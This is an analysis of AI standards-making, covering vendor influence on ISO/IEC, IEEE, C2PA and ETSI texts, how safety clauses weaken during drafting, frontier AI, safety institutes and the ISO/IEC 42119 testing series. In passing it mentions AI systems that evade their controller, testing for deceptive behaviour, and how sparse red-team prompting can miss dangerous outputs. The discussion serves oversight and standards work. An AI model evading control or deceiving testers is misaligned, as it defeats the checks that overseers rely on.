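| Case | Vendors' position | Change in their favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Voters' employers unlisted | None known | No evidence of capture |
| Other P7000 projects | Major developers nearly absent where membership is public | P7009 lost its scale from weak to strong | No known link to vendors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Large firms on the British committee | Drafts unpublished | Untestable |
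| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Editor probably from Huawei | Softer introduction, which ISO's rules explain | Body of the text untestable |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Project leader from Alibaba | Starting text favours model publishers | Open until publication |
| Content Credentials | Vendors wrote the text and run the trust list | C2PA dropped the request not to train AI on a work | Control certain, motive unknown |
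| EN 304 223 | Government wrote the text | Some duties softened, others tightened | Influence through open consultation |
| Harmonised standards | Companies and consultancies over half of the known experts | Drafts confidential | Untestable |

Content Credentials come closest to meeting the test for capture, because C2PA dropped a feature that creators could have used against AI companies, and its steering committee includes such companies. But it dropped references to people's identity at the same time, which suggests that it wanted to narrow the specification generally. C2PA was also never meant to constrain its members. "Capture" would fit only if ISO's member countries wanted a stricter text and could not get one.

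The harmonised standards provide the best evidence against capture. Global companies wanted Europe to stay close to the international texts, but the Commission still turned down ISO/IEC 42001. It limited the companies' influence because it had its own checklist and could withhold something they wanted. SC 42 has no public authority in that role, and ISO publishes whatever passes the ballot.

Four of the eight cases remain undecided, mainly because the drafts or the comments are secret. Critics and committees should both be cautious, because neither can show whether vendors weakened these texts.

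### What has been tried

The EU gives grants to consumer, union, environmental and small business organisations, and it also funds individuals through StandICT.eu, a fellowship programme for European standards experts. StandICT.eu's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* names a fellow in the United Kingdom on a project that the United Kingdom opposed, so the programme can fund experts to work on projects their own countries oppose. Because fellowships go to individuals rather than to groups representing a particular interest, a consultant with AI companies as clients might qualify as easily as a patients' advocate, unless the funder asks about clients and publishes the answer.

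India's BIS has put SC 42 forms, outlines and resolutions on its website, and without them nobody outside could have traced the six proposals. Other countries could do the same at almost no cost. Publishing working drafts is harder because national bodies sell the finished texts. It would be better to publish the comments. A committee already has to answer every comment on a committee draft, so when the work ends there is a record of who asked for what and what the editors did. If ISO released that record on the day it published the standard, sales would not suffer, and anyone could see which country asked for a "shall" to become a "should". Mirror committees would also have to disclose their members' employers, because otherwise the record would identify the source of a comment only as "United Kingdom" or "China".

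In 2023 SC 42 asked for its main terminology standard to be free, and in 2024 it asked the same for the amendment on generative AI. ETSI publishes all its standards for free, and IEEE offers IEEE 7000 as a free download. Free access helps small firms and researchers who want to criticise a standard, but it does little to stop vendors from capturing the process, because readers get the text after the vote.

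IEEE is the only body covered here with a numerical limit, capping each interest category at one-third of voters, though voters choose their own category. ISO gives each country one vote, which balances countries but leaves the balance of interests to each national mirror committee.

In 2024, SC 42 listed engaging consumers and society among its challenges. A year later it reported that this challenge was resolved, citing a project proposed by the OECD, a work plan with the World Economic Forum and a 15% rise in member countries. The OECD represents governments and the Forum mostly large companies, so neither speaks for consumers.

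In April 2024 SC 42 asked its convenors to give countries at least four weeks to answer questions that had not come up in a comment meeting. This may help a small national body more than another seat would, because a volunteer mirror committee that meets once a month can form a view in four weeks but can only abstain if given one week.

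## What happens to safety content during drafting

Safety-relevant clauses can lose force at any point between the first draft and publication, whether or not a vendor wants them to. The table lists six ways this can happen, each with the closest example from the eight cases.

| What happens | Closest case |
|---|---|
| A limit becomes a process | The British draft behind EN 304 223 required developers to validate that public training data would not compromise security, while the final text requires them to document where the data came from. |
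| "Shall" becomes "should" | The same consultation turned the ability to restore a system to a known good state from a requirement into a recommendation. |
| The document drops to a weaker type | IEEE announced P7010 as a standard and published it as a Recommended Practice. |
| The scope narrows | SC 42's project on AI nudging no longer mentions third-party audits or acceptable risk in its scope. |
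| The text arrives after the technology has moved on | IEEE 7014 on emulated empathy took five years, and IEEE then added a companion document for general-purpose AI. |
| Nobody proposes the clause | ISO/IEC TS 8200 has no visible provision for a system that evades its controller. |

Two of these examples fit the eight cases only loosely. No first text in those cases set a numerical limit on what a product may do, so committees had none to remove. The closest change was DSIT replacing a six-month interval for reviewing staff training with "regularly". No ISO project among the cases moved to a weaker document type, because TS 8200 and TS 25568 were Technical Specifications from the start.

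Some subjects are never demoted during drafting because they start in Technical Reports, which contain no requirements. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025), standards bodies confine fundamental rights and ethics to these reports for two reasons. The bodies' own rules tell drafters not to deal with legal compliance, and few people think a standards committee has the democratic legitimacy to settle such questions. These subjects are now less confined, since SC 42 is writing its ethics template as a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements, and JTC 21 has to cover fundamental rights.

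### When safety content survives or grows

A legal mandate lets someone outside the committee refuse a weak text, as the Commission did when it turned down ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the quality management standard, EN 18286, then had to go through a public enquiry, a review of all the comments and a further review as a harmonised standard before the national bodies held a formal vote. The technical boards had allowed JTC 21 to skip that vote.

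A mandate doesn't guarantee that the text is finished on time. After the standards missed their first deadline, the second request set a new one of August 2026, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's papers. A mandate also doesn't cover subjects outside the request, such as general-purpose models.

A funded sponsor can add safety content as well as defend it. DSIT paid for research and a consultation, and its final code included requirements on protecting model weights and deleting data that were not in the draft. But DSIT also dropped red teaming and the safeguards on outputs, so funding helps a safety clause only if the sponsor wants it.

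The most important factor in whether safety content survives drafting may be an existing test method, because a committee can then write down what engineers already do. IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 were both meant to grade products. IEEE 7001 includes its scale, and assessors can check the levels against a robot's log. The group drafting IEEE 7009 had no agreed test for some of the failures it had to cover, and its scale from weak to strong disappeared from the scope.

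These conditions tend to occur together. DSIT had money, a familiar subject and members who agreed on the goal, so the British code can't show which of the three was responsible for the result.

### Frontier AI

"Frontier AI" usually means highly capable general models that could have dangerous abilities. These are the hardest models for a standards body to handle because the Commission's request doesn't cover them, few test methods are settled, and the models change faster than committees work.

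In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi asked what standards bodies could usefully do about advanced AI. They interviewed 50 people, including standards writers, members of competing organisations, and people in government and companies who use standards. Their case study was bias in large language models, the models behind chatbots.

Bias is easier to assess in software that sorts people than in a chatbot. If a program ranks job applicants, an assessor can count how many from each group get an interview. A chatbot writes text for almost any purpose, so there is no single set of outcomes to count. It might use a stereotype in a children's story, or give worse answers in one language than in another. Other companies also build products on the model behind the chatbot, and its developer updates it often. Researchers therefore agree less about what a fair chatbot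 would be, and ISO can't publish a standard without consensus.

The interviewees raised several other problems:

- **Values.** Standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, and fairness is partly a moral question. One interviewee said that a standard built on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. This is the same 80% threshold as in the invented clause for recruitment software.
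- **Speed.** An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months, and the faster procedures are still slow compared with AI development.
- **Incentives.** Railways need a common gauge, so companies agree on one without being told to. A safety standard mostly protects other people, so companies adopt it when the law, their customers or their reputation gives them a reason.

These incentives explain a pattern in participation. Several interviewees said that some developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work. But OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, whose credentials are useful only if many companies' products can read them.

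Roberts and Ziosi reject two of the three ways forward they consider. They reject replacing the traditional bodies with newer organisations, as happened when the Internet Engineering Task Force took over internet standards, because companies needed common internet standards for their networks to work and do not need common safety standards in the same way. They also reject having the traditional bodies use their fast procedures more, because the resulting standards would get less scrutiny and still take longer to produce than those from consortia and government institutes.

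They propose that bodies such as ISO standardise "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is already well established, mainly through rules on processes and management. More agile organisations would write the "leading-edge" technical specifications, such as methods for testing the newest models. For example, a formal standard might require a developer to test for bias and record the results, while a consortium would write the benchmark used in the test.

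This is a sensible description of what standards bodies do well, and it fits EN 304 223, which mostly extends familiar security routines. It is harder to apply to serious harm, for two reasons.

Bias may be a poor guide to other subjects, and Roberts and Ziosi say they did not design their case study to represent every area. Countries disagree much less about whether a chatbot should help somebody make a nerve agent than about what is fair. They could still disagree about how much help is too much, but the argument from values is weaker here, though the argument from speed is just as strong.

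The other difficulty is that the strictest content would end up in the least binding documents. If the formal standard requires only "a suitable test", the developer chooses the test, much as a company chooses its own risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. To prevent this, the standard would have to make a particular outside method binding. That may not work in Europe, because the Commission has reportedly refused to cite standards that make an IEEE document a binding reference, and it might treat a consortium's benchmark the same way.

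### The role of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. By August 2024, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had set them up. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) argues that they should contribute to such standards because they combine technical staff with government authority, already work with each other across borders, and can bring together domestic companies and researchers.

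Fort also faults ISO and IEC for working only on what their members propose and for keeping most of their standards behind a paywall. She sees the institutes as a remedy for the paywall because they do not depend on income from selling standards. She also compares three groups of countries that could cooperate.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
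| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Fort would use all three at once, each for different standards. The drawback is that safety thresholds, which would do the most to constrain a dangerous model, would come from the group whose decisions the rest of the world has least reason to accept.

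Since then, the AI safety institutes have influenced standards mainly through their test methods. Roberts and Ziosi found that MLCommons and the Partnership on AI had formal liaisons with the ISO/IEC committees, but that ties between standards bodies and the institutes appeared weak. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

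The closest thing to Fort's proposal is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a project from Singapore on testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced it in April, when SC 42 met in the city. The project builds on testing tools from the government's media and technology regulator, and the announcement mentions Singapore's AI Safety Institute only as part of the country's wider efforts. But the proposal text, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, draws directly on the work of AI safety institutes, citing joint tests that their network ran in November 2024 and February 2025 and a guide to red teaming from Japan's institute.

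The institutes supplied methods, and a government took them to SC 42, the group Fort rated the most legitimate and the least responsive.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to combine two existing projects into a series on testing AI, and it has since added more parts. All four parts below are Technical Specifications.

| Part | Subject | Latest known stage |
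|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation through mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation | Second final draft, 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Working draft stage since April 2025 |
| 8 | Assessing generative AI that answers text with text | Working draft stage |

Part 3 has had the most trouble. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* (2025), countries voted on a final draft from 18 July to 12 September 2025, and in October ISO recorded that the draft had gone back to the committee. ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026) is the second attempt. The 2025 draft benefited from an existing method because it could cite established safety standards, including those for road vehicles, that already recommend mathematical proof for certain critical systems. It left the choice of method open because no single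 approach suits all AI systems.

Part 7 will be the standard for red-teaming. DSIT gave the lack of such a standard as a reason for dropping the subject from its code. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, Part 7 will offer guidance on identifying risks, planning attacks and reporting the results for every type of AI system. This guidance would probably not let DSIT write a firm requirement, but it would settle what red-teaming terms mean.

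Part 8 comes closest to testing frontier models. ISO lists it as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. Singapore calls it the first international standard for testing generative AI, although a Technical Specification carries less weight than an International Standard. The proposal narrows the subject in four ways:

- It treats safety as a part of "quality".
- It covers only systems that take text and return text, so an agent's actions in other software seem to fall outside it.
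- It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, and leaves out data poisoning and attempts to reconstruct the training data.
- It sets no numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts.

When a specification leaves out the number of prompts to test, testers who follow it can have very different chances of finding a problem. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to one in every 2,000 prompts of a certain kind. A tester who tries 50 such prompts has a 97.5% chance of finding nothing, while one who tries 6,000 has a 5% chance. Both could report a clean result under the same specification.

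A fixed minimum number of prompts could reward volume over skill, which is a good reason to leave it out. The calculation assumes that testers pick prompts at random, but a skilled attacker adjusts each prompt based on the last answer and may succeed within twenty. The drafters could instead require every report to state how many prompts the testers tried, how they produced them and how many succeeded. This would fit the proposal's existing promise of reproducible and comparable results.

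The proposal already had all these limits before the working group started. If the group publishes exactly this text, a comparison of drafts will show that no safety content was lost.

### What nobody proposes

None of the SC 42 proposals on ISO's April and July 2026 lists is about dangerous capabilities, loss of control or safety thresholds. The April list (ISO, 2026) has three proposals from SC 42, two on checking whether AI systems conform to a standard and one on how organisations should manage teamwork between people and machines. The July list has only one, which was also on the April list.

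Two monthly lists are a small sample and leave out preliminary work, but they fit Fort's point that ISO and IEC react to proposals rather than set their own agenda.

### Drafts from safety researchers

Some safety researchers have tried to supply the missing text. In October 2024, the AI Standards Lab, a small research group, published *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*. This catalogue, by Rokas Gipiškis, Koen Holtman and others, describes sources of risk in a model's development, training and use, and lists measures against them. They released it into the public domain, so a committee can copy any passage without asking.

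This removes an obstacle, because experts who volunteer a few hours a week seldom have time to survey the research. But somebody still has to turn a catalogue entry such as "developers can test for deceptive behaviour" into a clause that specifies who tests, when and how, and then defend that clause through a year or two of meetings. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. If a researcher submits a good draft and leaves, other people will probably decide what happens to it.

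NIST, the US standards institute, is trying "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes with broad input before a formal committee takes over. The British AI Standards Hub has also run a pilot that collects outside comments and passes them to committees. Some of the civil society groups interviewed doubted that anything short of full membership would give them influence.

Interviewees also said that some new full members slowed the work because they could not attend regularly and reopened questions that the others had almost settled. A safety group with one expert would probably do better to follow one project from start to finish than to take part occasionally in five.

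### How to measure what survives

The most direct way to find out what drafting does to safety content is to compare archived drafts clause by clause:

1. Collect every version, from the first text to the published standard.
2. List each clause that requires or recommends a measure against serious harm.
3. For each clause, record who must act, what they must do, by when, and whether the verb is "shall" or "should".
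4. Match the clauses across versions and mark each one as unchanged, stronger, weaker, dropped or new.

Suppose a first draft has 20 safety clauses. In the published standard, 11 are unchanged, three are stronger, four are weaker and two are gone, and the committee has added five. The total has risen to 23, but six of the original 20, or 30%, were weakened or removed. A fair study would report both figures and have two people classify the clauses independently to see how often they agree.

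Recording only the verb would not be enough. Replacing the empty "shall fully consider" in the outline of the generative AI guide with a recommendation addressed to developers would improve the text, but it would look like a loss in a count of verbs.

This kind of comparison was possible for EN 304 223 because DSIT and ETSI published the draft, the code and the standard for free. For most ISO projects, outsiders can see only fragments. For example, iTeh Standards offers a preview of Part 2 of the testing series in which ISO (2025) marks the changes between two versions from April and May 2025, and a similar file for Part 3. Most of the arguments about content are over by that stage.

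Even the scope, which ISO does publish, can mislead. The 2025 draft of Part 3 covers AI systems "that are part of larger systems". The catalogue entries for that draft and its 2026 successor word the scope differently and omit that phrase. Either the drafters changed the scope twice, or the catalogue doesn't follow the text closely. Outsiders know the narrower scopes of P7009 and the nudging project mainly from such entries, which is a reason for caution about those scopes too.

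### Why the comparison is rare

Committees keep most drafts confidential. Roberts and Ziosi say they needed interviews partly because there is very little public information on how standards are made. They say many bodies don't even disclose who proposed or drafted a text. They also found no public data on which companies adopt which standards. A researcher who joins a committee can see the drafts but normally can't publish them.

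Confidentiality has some benefits. Experts can suggest a wording and withdraw it if it doesn't work, without a newspaper or their employer holding them to it. A government can also give way on a point more easily if nobody outside the room knows its opening position.

Paywalls add to the problem. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for Part 2 of the testing series. If each of the 59 SC 42 standards that ISO counts towards the United Nations' goals cost the same, a researcher would pay about 9,400 francs for the set and still have only the final versions. Copyright also limits how much of the text the researcher can reproduce alongside the analysis.

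Standards bodies charge for standards because sales pay for their meetings and editing. Lewis and colleagues report that ISO and IEC have gone to court over the consequences of the EU ruling on access to harmonised standards, which leaves the future of paid access uncertain. Even if they lose, the ruling would not give the public access to ISO working drafts, because it concerns finished European standards.

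Committees could release their early drafts without giving up much income, because few companies would build a compliance programme on a working draft from two years earlier. If ISO released the working drafts and the committee draft once a standard was on sale, researchers could trace most safety clauses back to their first wording, even if the last draft stayed private.
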